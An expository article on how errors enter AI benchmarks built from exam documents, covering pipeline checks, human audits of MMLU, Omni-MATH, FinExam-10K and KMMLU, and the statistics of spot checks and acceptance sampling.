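Comparing the official keys of repeated questions wouldn't reveal a lost exponent either. The same program extracted every printing, so if it dropped the exponent once, it probably dropped it every time, and the keys would still agree.

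### Separating source errors from pipeline errors

*CombiGraph-Vis* used a longer pipeline, which involved parsing Persian PDFs of Iran's informatics olympiad, translating the text into English with a language model, and separating out the images by hand. The paper distinguishes errors in the original source from pipeline errors, which come from the parser, the translation or the annotators.

When translating from Persian, which is written from right to left, the language model sometimes reversed lists, turning "7, 10, 11" into "11, 10, 7". If these are answer options and the key is "option 1", the key points to 11 instead of 7 after translation. The checking procedure therefore looks up the value of the correct option in the Persian text and finds that value among the English options.

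The procedure has two phases, both run mostly by language models. In the first, three AI critics examine each problem. One looks for typos and translation slips that change the meaning, such as "at least" turned into "at most" or a missing "distinct". Another compares the answer in the worked solution with the stored key. The paper defines the third, the Logical Soundness Critic, as checking the reasoning, but its prompt forbids that. The critic checks only whether the solution seems to address the same problem and whether it mentions that the exam question was changed. The typo critic's prompt also forbids solving the problem, so nothing in this phase tests the mathematics.

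Asking whether the solution addresses the same problem is still useful. To fail a solution, the critic must find at least two signs of a mismatch in the text, such as different starting quantities or a different kind of answer. The solution printed under Asma's problem would probably fail this check, because it counts subsets of the numbers from 1 to 1,001 instead of questions about 2,013 numbers.

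The critics run three times on each problem, and another model keeps the findings that a majority of the runs support. This still produced many false alarms. Problems flagged with "major issues" typically had only small typos. The team therefore sent every problem with any issue to the second phase, which costs more but misses fewer errors.

The second phase separates pipeline errors from source errors by doing the comparisons in a fixed order. A model first compares the English text with the Persian text from the competition's official website. If they differ, it must record a pipeline error and stop. The model may look for mistakes in the Persian original only if the translation is faithful, and it needs a proof or a counterexample to call something a source error. A short or vague official solution doesn't count as one. Another model writes out the official solution in full to check whether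 a suspicious step is wrong or just poorly explained. Models fix the small errors, and people handle the serious flaws and image problems.

In MathNet, the website copy is a better standard for comparison than the OCR text because it did not come from the PDF parser, so it may still contain an exponent that the parser dropped. However, the website sometimes has only hints or no solution, and then the English solution comes from the PDF with nothing to compare it to.

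The procedure also has a rule that makes some source errors almost impossible to find. If the official source marks an option as correct, the models must accept it, and if a proof arrives at a different value, they must assume that the mistake is in the proof. Suppose an official key gives 12, the right answer is 15, and the printed proof correctly derives 15. The models must then find and repair an "error" in a correct proof.

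The rule against models overruling the answer key makes some sense, because official solutions are short and the team found that models often mistake a skipped step for a false one. Without the rule, the models would probably replace more right answers than wrong ones. The one exception is when the source reads "Option ? is correct" and a person has guessed the answer. The models may then change the answer to match the proof. The paper doesn't report how many errors fell into each category, so it's unclear how often the rule mattered.

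### The lost exponent, check by check

The divisor question from the previous section, in which 2¹⁰ became 210 and the key stayed 11, shows how these kinds of checks differ.

Many pipelines test whether the LaTeX compiles, meaning that the typesetting program accepts it. This catches a missing bracket, but 210 is valid LaTeX, so the item passes.

The next check compares the extracted text with the OCR text. If the OCR step lost the exponent, the two texts are identical. If the OCR text correctly has 2^10 and a language model lost the exponent later, the texts differ only slightly. The correct LaTeX version adds four characters, two dollar signs and two braces. The wrong version makes only three changes, adding two dollar signs and dropping the caret. By a simple character count, the wrong version is therefore closer to the OCR text than the correct one. Wen and colleagues don't say which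 similarity measure or cut-off they use. A program that looked specifically at carets, minus signs and digits would detect the missing caret, but only if the OCR text had it.

"How many positive divisors has 210?" is a normal school question, so a reader who judges whether it is plausible will accept it. The reader would become suspicious only by thinking about the key, which is 11. A number has exactly 11 divisors only if it is the tenth power of a prime, and 210 isn't one.

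Solving the problem independently does reveal the error, because the solver gets 16 and the key lists 11. But the disagreement doesn't show whether the solver made a mistake, the key is wrong, or the question is garbled, so someone has to look into it. And if an AI solver answers 11 from memory, the item passes.

Comparing the item with the page shows the error and how to fix it, because the 10 is raised on the page but not in the item. A vision-language model can also detect this if it reads the small digits correctly.

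It matters where the exponent disappeared. The table also includes the case in which the exam board itself printed 210 by mistake:

| Check | Lost in OCR | Lost when a model rewrote the text | Missing on the printed page |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX compiles | passes | passes | passes |
| Similar to the OCR text | passes | probably passes | passes |
| Plausible to a reader | passes | passes | passes |
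| Solved independently | caught | caught | caught |
| Compared with the page | caught | caught | passes |

Solving seems the better check here only because the question is easy. On a hard olympiad problem, a solver who disagrees with the key may be wrong, and working out who is right can take hours. Comparing a hard problem with its page takes about as long as comparing an easy one. MathNet uses AI to compare items with their pages but has no independent solving, so if 210 were printed in the booklet itself, the item would pass every automatic check.

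## How many bad questions turn up when people reread a whole benchmark?

The most direct way to find what the automatic checks missed is to have people read the finished benchmark. Few teams have done this for sets with thousands of items, and the share of bad items they found ranges from well under 1% to about a quarter, mostly because they counted different things as errors. Most of these sets came from websites or images rather than straight from PDFs, but they have many of the same faults, such as lost figures, questions cut off from their context, and options in the wrong place.

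### Reading the questions without checking the answers

The Omni-MATH team removed only 1.2% of its olympiad problems after reading through them. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) then had a mathematician read the remaining 4,428 twice more.

They first made sure every problem compiled in LaTeX. The mathematician then checked whether each problem contained a question and all the information needed to solve it, and whether a grader that only compares final answers could mark it. Some entries were parts b and c of a problem that began in another entry. The mathematician searched online for missing material and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when that failed.

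The result, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems (14.6%). The team also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading:

| Tag | Problems | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 115 | the key holds only a phrase such as "Yes, proven" |
| Image | 61 | the original problem came with a figure |
| Estimation | 54 | the contest gave partial credit for close guesses, but the key holds one exact value |
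| Should delete | 25 | the entry is empty, a duplicate, not a question, or contains its own solution |

The tags add up to 255 because some problems have more than one.

The 14.6% is the share of problems that were edited, not an error rate, because some edits supplied missing information and others only removed stray formatting. Ballon and colleagues don't report how many there were of each. They also describe tagging as one kind of edit, so the edited and tagged problems may overlap. Between 647 and 894 problems, or 14.6% to 20.2% of the set, had an edit, a tag or both.

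The tags also cover both fatal errors and milder ones. When the team gave GPT-5 the 61 image problems, it responded in 28 cases that it did not have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. In the other 33, it either made extra assumptions or did not need the figure.

One of the 28 reads "What is the perimeter of the figure shown if x=3?", with no figure. GPT-5 asked for the diagram or the side lengths. The key is 23, because the missing figure has sides of 4, 3, 6 and 10. The grader, Omni-Judge, is a language model that the Omni-MATH team trained to compare answers with keys. It marked 27 of the 28 replies incorrect, including this one, and a second grader, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 incorrect. The only sensible response to these questions scores zero, while a model that has memorized the key from its training data gets the point.

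Memorization probably plays a part. One question marked for deletion asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular 2023 tournament. Nobody could know this without the tournament's question papers, yet GPT-5 gave the answer listed in the benchmark.

Ballon and colleagues did not revise the keys, partly because they had no reliable answers to check them against for the hardest problems. They still came across bad keys while comparing two graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, which disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers to the 4,181 untagged problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and found that the dataset was at fault in 14. Eleven had a wrong or incomplete key, and three had an ambiguous question. The ambiguity had gone unnoticed in both readings and became clear only when someone tried to solve the problem.

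One of the incomplete keys is for a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, which is 5 × 17. There are infinitely many pairs, because any solution (*m*, *n*) with *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1) leads to another, (5*m* − *n*, *m*). This rule turns (2, 1) into (9, 2), and (9, 2) into (43, 9). GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions required answers to match the key.

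If dataset errors cause 14% of all 338 disagreements, there are about 47 more bad items, or 1.1% of the untagged problems. The true number is probably higher, because when the key is wrong and GPT-5 is right, two competent graders will usually both mark the answer wrong. They then agree, and the item never gets into the sample.

### Checking the answers as well

MMLU is the best-known benchmark whose answer keys people have checked on a large scale. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024, final version 2025), Gema, Ong and colleagues had 14 annotators check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, or 5,700 of 14,042 questions (41%). Ten subjects have exactly 100 questions, so the annotators checked those completely.

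For each item, the annotators searched online for the same question and options. If they found it, they compared MMLU's key with the source's answer, but still decided for themselves which answer was right. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, government websites and similar sources. They recorded, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the key.

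| Error type | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | it refers to an earlier question | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | one option has become two | 0.44% |
| No correct answer | someone cut five options to four and dropped the right one | 0.62% |
| Several correct answers | another option is a synonym of the right one | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | the source gives B and MMLU has C | 1.42% |
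| **Total** | | **6.49%** |

In the sample, 338 of the 5,700 questions (5.9%) had an error. The estimate for the whole set is higher because it weights each subject by its size. Professional law has 1,534 questions, more than any other subject, and 18% of its sampled questions had errors. By this estimate, about 30% of the bad questions in MMLU are in law. The paper gives a rate of more than 9% in one sentence, but this does not fit the table and probably comes from an earlier version that covered fewer subjects.

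Gema and colleagues don't estimate how many errors came from parsing. The students who assembled MMLU from free online material left little documentation, so mistakes usually can't be traced. But the cause is fairly clear in some subjects, such as college chemistry. The sample includes all 100 college chemistry questions, and 25 have errors. When a question ran over several lines, the parser often stored its last part as option A and lost option D. The annotators recorded 21 wrong keys in chemistry and no unclear options, so they presumably labeled many of these questions "wrong key".

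Virology has the highest error rate, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. Of these, 33 have a wrong answer key, including some as simple as what a pandemic is. Gema and colleagues suspect a parser had trouble with the textbook that most of these questions come from. They also attribute most of the unclear options across MMLU to parsing.

In law, 11 of the 18 faulty questions have more than one correct answer, probably because they don't specify a jurisdiction. Parsing does not explain the law errors. Most of the formal logic questions come from a textbook publisher's website, and nobody knows why so many of the answer keys are wrong. One key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, though the two mean the same thing.

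Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. Gema and colleagues measured how well three annotators agreed on whether items were faulty in five of the worst subjects. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The 57% for virology would probably have been somewhat different with other annotators.

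In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked all 10,198 multiple-choice questions in their set twice, including the keys. They took the questions from preparation material for two finance qualifications, the CFA and the FRM, and don't state whether the material was in PDFs. Three reviewers with finance training divided the questions by exam level and checked each one's text, options, key and worked explanation. The lead curator then read every question again.

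They corrected the question or options in 221 items (2.17%), the explanation in 109, the metadata in 102, and the answer key in only 36 (0.35%). They recorded one main outcome per item, so a few of the 221 may also have had wrong answer keys.

Wrong keys are about a quarter as common as in MMLU. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues had already dropped 1,484 records without a worked explanation. An explanation makes a wrong key easier to notice, and sources that provide one may also be more careful.

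The reviewers may also have missed some wrong keys. The people who checked the highest CFA level and the second part of the FRM were still preparing for those exams, and the lead curator had passed only the first CFA level. All 17 models the team later tested failed the same 47 questions, even though these contained all the necessary information. Some of the 47 are surely just difficult, but wrong keys would produce the same pattern.

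### Correct keys for questions nobody can answer

After both readings, Lin and colleagues found a much bigger problem. The text of 2,573 of the 10,198 items (25.2%) lacks something a solver needs. Finance exams often put several questions under one case description, table or chart, which is lost when the questions become separate items. The reviewers restored the missing material where they could recover it from the source, and kept the item even where they could not.

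They had made substantive changes to only 468 items in total, so at least 2,105 items that can't be answered from the text went through two expert readings without a substantive change. Lin and colleagues call this a data representation issue and point out that the original exam question may be sound, but a model that receives only the item has to guess.

The 25.2% is uncertain. The team sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by how many models had answered them correctly, and someone checked 30 from each group by hand. The team used these 90 judgements to calibrate an automatic labeller, which found all 23 incomplete items in the sample and wrongly flagged two others. The lead curator then rechecked every hard question by hand.

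| Difficulty | Incomplete in the sample | Incomplete in the final count |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 30 (3%) | 649 of 6,578 (10%) |
| Medium | 5 of 30 (17%) | 859 of 2,183 (39%) |
| Hard | 17 of 30 (57%) | 1,065 of 1,437 (74%) |

The sample implies about 1,400 incomplete items in the whole set, or 14%, little more than half the final count. Some of the gap could be chance, since the sample had only 30 questions per group, but the labeller may also flag too many easy and medium questions. The count for the hard group is more reliable because a person looked at every item, and those 1,065 questions alone make up 10% of the set.

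### Corrections that have little to do with the answer

A team can also revise a large share of a benchmark without finding many wrong answers. OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions that test how well models read text in images, and people had already checked its answers. Ant Group's GuangJian Team audited all 10,000 questions for *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), a report on its own OCR models, and revised 2,449 of them (24.5%) to make OCRBench v2.1.

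The team changed the format of the answer in 1,550 samples, for example by removing styling code from a table. It reworded the instructions in 584, for example to make clear which fields a model should extract from a form, and corrected the reference answer in 626. These numbers add up to more than 2,449 because some samples had changes to both the question and the answer.

The 626 corrected answers (6.3%) are the figure to compare with other audits, but not all were fatal errors. They include wrong option letters in maths questions and swapped values in forms, but also currency symbols made uniform and questions given more acceptable answers. The team doesn't report how many people did the audit. It has an interest in the outcome because it tests its own models on the revised set, but it has released the corrected answers for others to check.

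*From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 7.66% of *KMMLU* (2024), a set of 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams. This figure needs even more care because no person read the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 2,642 of them, and a simple text-matching rule found 42 more in which the question gives away the answer.

GPT-4o's instructions covered only the completeness, notation and language of each question, so the 7.66% doesn't count wrong answer keys. Almost half of the flags (1,284) were for unclear or ungrammatical language, and the instructions' example of bad grammar is a spacing error between words. Another 846 were for faulty notation, such as "m2" for m², and the remaining 512 were for a missing table, formula, image or other information. Notation errors and missing information, the two kinds most likely to make a question unanswerable,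 together affect 3.9% of the set.

Hong and colleagues reviewed a smaller set, KMMLU-Redux, by hand. It consists of 2,587 of KMMLU's harder questions, from 100 technical qualification exams. They don't report how many questions they removed because of errors, so the review gives no human error rate for KMMLU.

They also built KMMLU-Pro, which is the closest of these sets to a benchmark extracted from PDFs. They downloaded official exam papers for Korean professional licences, such as those for patent attorneys and accountants, and used GPT-4o to transcribe them. Because GPT-4o had trouble with tables and low-resolution files, 23 annotators reviewed the transcriptions, retyped tables and described images in words where possible. This took eight working days and cost about $14,000, or roughly $5 for each of the 2,822 questions. The annotators must have seen how often GPT-4o garbled a question,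 but Hong and colleagues did not publish a count. They also assumed the answer keys were correct because the government had issued them.

### The measured rates side by side

The table includes the Taiwanese exam set and the first reading of Omni-MATH for comparison.

| Set | Source | What the audit covered | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, original team | contest pages and a forum | all 4,481 problems | 1.2% removed |
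| Omni-MATH, Ballon and colleagues | the same | 4,428 questions, not the keys | 14.6% edited, 5.6% tagged, with possible overlap |
| MMLU, Gema and colleagues | free online material | questions and keys of 5,700 out of 14,042 items | 6.49% estimated for the whole set, including 1.42% wrong keys |
| FinExam-10K, Lin and colleagues | finance exam preparation material | questions and keys of all 10,198 items | 2.17% question or options, 0.35% keys, 25.2% missing context |
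| OCRBench v2, *PolyOCR-Venus* | images containing text | questions and answers of all 10,000 items | 24.5% revised, including 6.3% reference answers |
| KMMLU, Hong and colleagues | crawled exam websites | 35,030 questions, mostly by GPT-4o, not the keys | 7.66% flagged |
| KMMLU-Pro, Hong and colleagues | mostly official PDFs | transcriptions of 2,822 questions, not the keys | not published |
| Taiwanese exams, Huang and colleagues | official PDFs | 255,854 published items, for missing context | 0.85% withdrawn |

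The figures in the last column should not be averaged because the audits count errors differently. A misplaced space counts as an error in KMMLU, while a question missing its chart can count as accepted in FinExam-10K. Comparing only wrong answer keys doesn't help much. Only three of the audits report a figure for them, ranging from 0.35% to 6.3%, and the highest includes changes that did not fix a wrong answer.

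Some audits didn't check the answer keys, so including them in an average would treat those keys as correct. That is wrong for at least one question set, since Ballon and colleagues' sample of 100 disagreements contained 11 bad keys.

The choice of benchmarks probably pushes the average up, because people tend to audit a benchmark after finding mistakes in it. Ballon and colleagues noticed the faults in Omni-MATH while using it, and other people had publicised errors in MMLU before Gema and colleagues began. Adding the hand-written FrontierMath would raise the average further, since its AI-assisted review led to changes in 42% of the problems, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

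Reviewers also choose suspicious questions within a set. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a set of questions about PDF documents. Its corrections come from questions that one AI system answered confidently but got wrong according to the key. This finds bad keys efficiently, but it gives an error rate only for the suspicious questions, and the team states that it has not measured the rate for the whole set. The team left about 95 other questions unchanged because it could not prove their disputed keys wrong.

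## What does a random spot check say about the error rate?

Most teams can't read a whole benchmark, so they do a spot check, in which they read a random sample and estimate the error rate from it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed publications that introduce datasets. Only 18% of those with human annotators reported an error rate. Of the 80 rates in the survey, 64 came from a subset of the data, and the median sample had 200 items. Almost all of these estimates had very wide margins of error.

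The examples below assume a benchmark of 30,000 items, about the size of MathNet, and a reviewer who recognises every bad item. Real reviewers overlook some, so a real spot check gives weaker evidence than these examples.

### When the sample has no errors

If a share *p* of the items is bad, a random item is sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one bad item is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sample of 100:

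| Bad items in the set of 30,000 | Error rate | Chance that the sample has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 150 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 600 | 2% | 87% |
| 900 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 99% |

A set with 300 bad items therefore has a 37% chance of getting through a check of 100 items without a single error.

If a random sample of 100 items contains no errors, the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate *p* is 2.95%. This is the solution to (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so at any higher error rate, a sample of 100 would be clean less than 5% of the time. In a set of 30,000 items, a 2.95% error rate would mean about 885 bad items.

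The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 items. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3. Some statistics programs print 3.6% for 100 items because they compute a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% on each side.

The 95% means that an auditor who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular set has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 2.95%, since that chance also depends on how accurate such sets usually are.

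The same formula gives the number of clean items an auditor needs to show that the rate is below some limit. The hours assume five minutes for a short exam question and half an hour for an olympiad problem, as before:

| To show a rate below | Clean items needed | Hours, exam questions | Hours, olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 | 30 |
| 3% | 99 | 8 | 50 |
| 2% | 149 | 12 | 75 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 | 150 |
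| 0.5% | 598 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 | 1,500 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did this calculation for logs of AI agents and also got 59 for a limit of 5%. They give 99 for a limit of 2.5%, but the correct figure is 119, and 99 is the figure for a limit of 3%.

### When the sample has errors

Suppose a reviewer finds three bad items in a random sample of 100. The best single estimate of the error rate is 3%, or 900 bad items in the 30,000-item set, but the plausible range is wide, from 0.6% to 8.5%. These limits come from the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower limit is the error rate at which a sample of 100 would contain three or more bad items only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the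 time.

| Errors in 100 items | 95% interval for the rate | Bad items in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 10 to 1,630 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | 70 to 2,110 |
| 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 190 to 2,560 |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 490 to 3,390 |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 1,470 to 5,290 |

Checking 100 random items is enough to distinguish a fairly clean set from one where a fifth of the questions are broken, but not a 1% error rate from a 3% one.

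Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the error rate in the sample. For three errors in 100 it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, and for zero errors it runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the whole set has no errors. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, strongly advise against it because it fails when the error rate is near zero. They recommend the exact interval, which tends to be a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, is usually narrower and runs from 1.0% to 8.5% for three errors in 100.

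Reporting an interval matters more than which formula is used, but the formula can shift the result. *OmniCoT* (2026), a set of generated questions about panoramic images, reports a Wald interval for 10 wrong answers in a sample of 348, with an upper limit of 4.6% for the error rate. The Wilson interval for the same counts goes up to 5.2%, which allows for roughly 120 more bad items in a set of 20,560.

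*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about driving scenes, uses the Wilson interval. Annotators who couldn't see the stored answers disagreed with three of 365, which gives an interval of 0.28% to 2.39% for the error rate. The paper also runs a test that rejects a true rate of 5% or more, and describes this as certifying the benchmark. The evidence does support a rate below 5%, but whether 5% is good enough depends on how the benchmark will be used.

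Halving the width of an interval requires checking about four times as many items. If the true error rate is around 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 items, and estimating it to within half a point takes about 4,500.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) extracted 11,990 questions from the PDFs of a Ukrainian examination for appellate judges, then extracted them again with a second program that shared no code with the first. In a pilot of 200 items, the two programs agreed on the question, options and key for all but one. Over the full set, 192 items (1.6%) failed at least one of these comparisons, about three times the pilot's rate of 0.5%. Sampling error alone could explain the difference. The exact interval for one failure in 200 goes up to 2.8%, and at a true rate of 1.6%, a sample of 200 will have at most one failure about 17%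 of the time. A disagreement between the programs also does not always mean that the published item has an error.

### Why the size of the set hardly matters

A set ten times as large doesn't need a sample ten times as large. The size of the set doesn't appear in the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because the chance that a random item is bad depends only on the share of bad items.

The formula is slightly off, since it treats every draw as if the earlier items were back in the pool. An auditor who never reads the same item twice learns a little more. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Here is the largest number of bad items that a clean sample of 100 leaves room for, at the same 95% level:

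| Items in the set | Bad items still possible | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 30,000 | 883 | 2.94% |
| 255,854 | 7,549 | 2.95% |

The last row has as many items as the published Taiwanese exam set. Its bound on the error rate is almost the same as for a set of 1,000 items, but it allows 270 times as many bad items.

Klie and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the simple formula is fine when the sample is less than a tenth of the set. But they inspect small batches during annotation, where the exact formula can save a lot of reading.

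*SALUS* (2026) is just over that line. It checked 200 random tasks from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found that 68 of them (34%) were wrong. The simple formula gives an interval of about 28% to 41%. Correcting for the size of the set lowers the upper end to about 40%, but the benchmark clearly has a problem with or without the correction.

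### Accepting or rejecting a whole set

Often a builder only needs to know whether the set is good enough to release, not its error rate. Acceptance sampling is a way to decide this. A plan sets a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*. The auditor reads *n* random items and accepts the set if at most *c* of them are bad.

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, developed the method for manufactured parts. In their example, parts arrive in lots of 1,000, and normally 1% are defective. They want at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot in which 5% are defective. Their charts give a sample of 130 parts. The inspector accepts the lot if at most three of these are defective and otherwise checks the whole lot. At the normal defect rate, the inspector checks an average of 164 parts per lot.

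The consumer's risk is the chance that a plan accepts a bad set, and the producer's risk is the chance that it rejects a good one. The operating characteristic curve shows both by plotting the chance of acceptance against the true error rate. The plan accepts a set if the sample has at most *c* bad items, so the chance of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of finding 0, 1, and so on up to *c* bad items.

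Suppose a benchmark builder considers 0.1% bad items fine and 1% unacceptable, and wants both risks to be at most 5%. Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for the smallest plan:

- With *c* = 0, the sample must have 299 items to keep the consumer's risk at 5%. But a good set fails 26% of the time.
- With *c* = 1, it must have 473 items, and a good set fails 8% of the time.
- With *c* = 2, it must have 628 items. A good set now fails only 2.6% of the time, so the search stops.

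These are points on the operating characteristic curves of three plans:

| True error rate | Accepted by (100, 0) | Accepted by (299, 0) | Accepted by (628, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The plan that requires 299 clean items protects users against a 1% error rate as well as the larger plan does, but it fails a set with only 30 bad items in 30,000 about a quarter of the time. A builder might then draw new samples until one passes, which would remove the protection.

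Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can require up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees. They also describe double sampling, which draws a second sample only if a small first one leaves doubt about the set. Dodge and Romig saw little point in drawing more than two samples, because of the cost of interrupting the work and drawing more.

The consumer's risk is the chance that a batch at the unacceptable error rate passes. Klie and colleagues misread it when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of" the consumer's risk. How many accepted batches are bad also depends on how many bad ones people submit. Suppose 100 benchmarks are tested with the plan (628, 2). If half have 1% bad items and half have 0.1%, about 95% of the accepted ones are good. If 95 have 1% and only five have 0.1%, the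 plan accepts about five of each. Dodge and Romig noted in 1929 that consumers would prefer a promise about the lots they receive, but left it out because nobody could be sure how often a producer would submit bad lots.

Their work and later military tables led to the standards that industry uses today. Vandenbemden (2026), writing in *Quality* magazine, traces the current international standard, ISO 2859-1, back to the American military standard MIL-STD-105. The third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 edition in January. It no longer includes the operating characteristic curve of every plan and instead explains how to construct one.

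Part 1 is a poor fit for most benchmarks, though, because it assumes a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process, and a benchmark release is usually a one-off. It organises plans by the acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defects that counts as acceptable, and protects consumers by tightening inspection when quality drops. Part 2, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers isolated lots. Its plans are based on the quality level that the consumer wants to reject, and the chance of accepting a lot that bad is usually below 10%.

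### Errors that fall together

Dodge and Romig warn against mixing products from different processes in one lot, as does the ISO standard. A benchmark built from PDFs is a mixed lot, because each exam paper has its own layout and a parser may handle one perfectly and garble the next. The shifted answer grid that Huang and colleagues found is an extreme case.

Clustered errors cause problems when a reviewer saves time by checking many questions from each of a few papers, but not when the sample is a simple random draw from the full list of items.

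In a constructed example, 30,000 items come from 1,500 papers with 20 questions each. The answer grid has shifted in 45 of the papers, making 15 of the 20 keys wrong in each. All other items are correct, so 675 items, or 2.25%, are bad. One reviewer picks ten papers at random and reads all 200 questions in them. There's a 74% chance that none of the ten has a shifted grid and the reviewer finds no errors. Otherwise the reviewer finds at least 15 bad items and estimates an error rate of 7.5% or more. The estimate is never close to 2.25%. Another reviewer reads one question from each of 200 papers and has only about a 1% chance of finding no errors.

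The design effect puts a number on this loss. Let *m* be the number of items the reviewer reads in each paper, and let *r* be the correlation between two items from the same paper. If *r* = 0, a bad item says nothing about its neighbours. If *r* = 1, every paper is entirely good or entirely bad. The design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

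The formula comes from the variance of a sum. One item has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). For *m* items from one paper, the variance of the sum consists of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of size *rv*, which add up to *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If the items were independent, it would be *mv*.

Reading 20 questions in each of ten papers with *r* = 0.5 gives a design effect of 10.5, so the 200 items carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. If all 200 are clean, the rule for independent items gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate. With 19 items the bound is nearly 15%, or some 4,400 bad items. The 15% figure is only approximate, because the design effect describes variance and the bound depends on the chance of seeing no errors, but it shows roughly how far off the 1.5% bound is.

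The table shows what 200 items are worth when a reviewer divides them among papers in different ways:

| Papers | Items per paper | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 182 | 133 |
| 40 | 5 | 143 | 67 |
| 20 | 10 | 105 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 69 | 19 |

The right value of *r* is rarely known in advance. It is about 0.74 in the example with the shifted grids, but would be near zero for scattered OCR slips. An auditor can estimate it from a pilot that reads a few items in each of many papers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) estimates *r* for automatic graders that mark several answers to the same question. It uses the formula (*B* − *W*)/(*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*), where *B* measures how much the error rate varies between groups of answers and *W* measures how much errors vary within them. The design effect goes back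 to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

Mohl and colleagues assume independent samples and expect correlation to have a modest effect in most cases. They say strong correlation could make their intervals too wide. But an auditor who reads several items per exam paper and ignores *r* gets an interval that is too narrow.

The simplest way to draw a random sample is to shuffle the full list of questions and read the first 200. In a set of 1,500 papers with 20 questions each, this covers about 188 papers. Drawing papers first and then one question from each also works, but if some papers have fewer questions than others, their questions are more likely to be drawn. Picking papers with probability proportional to their number of questions corrects this.

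The only real argument for checking many questions per paper is that opening ten PDFs takes less time than opening 188. This makes sense if finding the page takes longer than checking the question, but two or three questions per paper is usually the sensible limit. When a sampled question is bad, checking the other questions from its paper is a good way to find more errors. But those extra questions have to stay out of the estimate, because the auditor chose them for coming from the same paper as a known error.

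### Sampling each group separately

Stratified sampling means dividing the set into groups, drawing a random sample from each, and weighting each group's error rate by its share of the set. For an extracted benchmark, the most useful groups are probably based on source and format, such as digital files and scans, because the extraction process differs between them.

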